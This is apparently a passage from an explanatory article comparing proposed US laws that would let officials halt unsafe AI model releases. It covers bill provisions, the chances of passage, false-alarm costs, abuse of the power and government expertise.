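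The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released or internally used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the draft's emergency power as one to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

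The SAFE AI Act would give Commerce this emergency power almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Until then, officials could stop the imagined developer's launch but might never hear about its test results. Congress could fix that by requiring developers to report alarming results from the first day.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what grounds |
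|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody, under its four main requirements | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, once the model is on offer | An incident outside testing |
| Great American AI Act draft | A judge, at an attorney general's request | A violation of the act, including a broken framework |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at Commerce's request | A near-term risk of a very large disaster |
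| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government, through a regulator in Commerce | A dangerous model, without binding federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | No approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger |

Some members of Congress would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with up to 20 years in prison for violations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to have a federal charter to operate and high-risk systems to be approved before release. The charter plan is only a framework so far, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal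 Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The Sanders-Casar pause would apply whether or not anyone had found a model unsafe, which makes it simpler to enforce than a duty to halt but far more costly.

### Could any of these bills pass?

Obernolte hopes to get the summer's legislation through the House before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Lieu also wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then, but the bill was still in committee in late November.

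Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the new Congress. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there is bipartisan interest in several areas, but the scope and timing of any laws are uncertain.

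### Would a halt help China?

Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry because he considers it critical to global competition, according to AP. The worry is that an American developer would stop while a Chinese competitor carried on. This is a serious objection to pausing all development, but a duty to halt would apply only to models found unsafe. If American developers were six months ahead, a four-week halt would shorten the affected developer's lead by about 15 percent and leave the others' leads unchanged. Nor would a model that breaks into American hospitals help the United States compete with China.

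The objection is stronger when nobody knows how to fix the fault, because the halt could last for years. It is also stronger when people can already download a Chinese model with the same dangerous ability. Congress could let officials consider how much danger a release would add beyond that of models already available. But a broad exception would let every developer cite its competitors, so the developer should have to prove that an equally dangerous model is already in use.

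### What if the alarm is false?

Tests can flag safe models as dangerous. Suppose 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. For every 100 models tested, it would flag on average 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be safe.

With the costs in the earlier example, catching the 4.5 dangerous models would prevent $675 million of harm. Testing all hundred models would cost $200 million, and imposing the full delay on all 14 flagged models would cost another $560 million. The rule would therefore cost $85 million more than it saved. But suppose each flagged model were first paused briefly, at a cost of $10 million, while a better test cleared the safe ones. Only the dangerous models would then need the full delay. The total cost would fall to $520 million, less than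 the harm prevented, so the rule would be worthwhile.

A sensible statute would therefore make the first halt automatic but short, and require stronger evidence to extend it. The Kill Switch Act partly does this by giving the department five days to answer a company's request for reconsideration, but the request would fail if the department didn't answer in time.

### Could officials misuse the power?

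An official who can stop a release can also threaten a company for political reasons. A federal judge has already found that the government punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon. Schiff's approval system may be the most exposed to such abuse, because an official could delay a product by doing nothing.

Anthropic proposes requiring a judge's approval. This need not be slow, because federal judges can already issue emergency orders, lasting up to 14 days, without first hearing from the other side. A statute could also let Commerce impose a halt for a few days on its own if it published its reasons and then went to court. The judge could review secret evidence about a hacking technique privately. Officials already have vague powers they can use against a developer. A statute with a stated trigger and a time limit might leave them less room for abuse, provided it also barred them from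 using the older powers to do the same thing.

### Does the government know enough?

Regulators make mistakes even about familiar machines. NHTSA's staff considered investigating the airbag failures in General Motors cars in 2007 and again in 2010, and declined both times. AI models are newer than cars and change faster, and AI companies can usually pay their engineers far more than the government can.

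The Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. That would help, but the Kill Switch Act sets the same amount as the minimum computing cost of training a single covered model. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put evaluators inside the companies might make better use of a small staff, because evaluators could watch the developers' own tests instead of rebuilding them all.

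Congress could also write the duty to depend less on government expertise. The developer would have to test for a few specified dangers, report within 24 hours any result that reasonably suggested one, and hold the model back until the developer had shown an outside evaluator that the problem was fixed. Officials would still need enough knowledge to recognize a bad explanation, but they wouldn't have to discover the flaw themselves.
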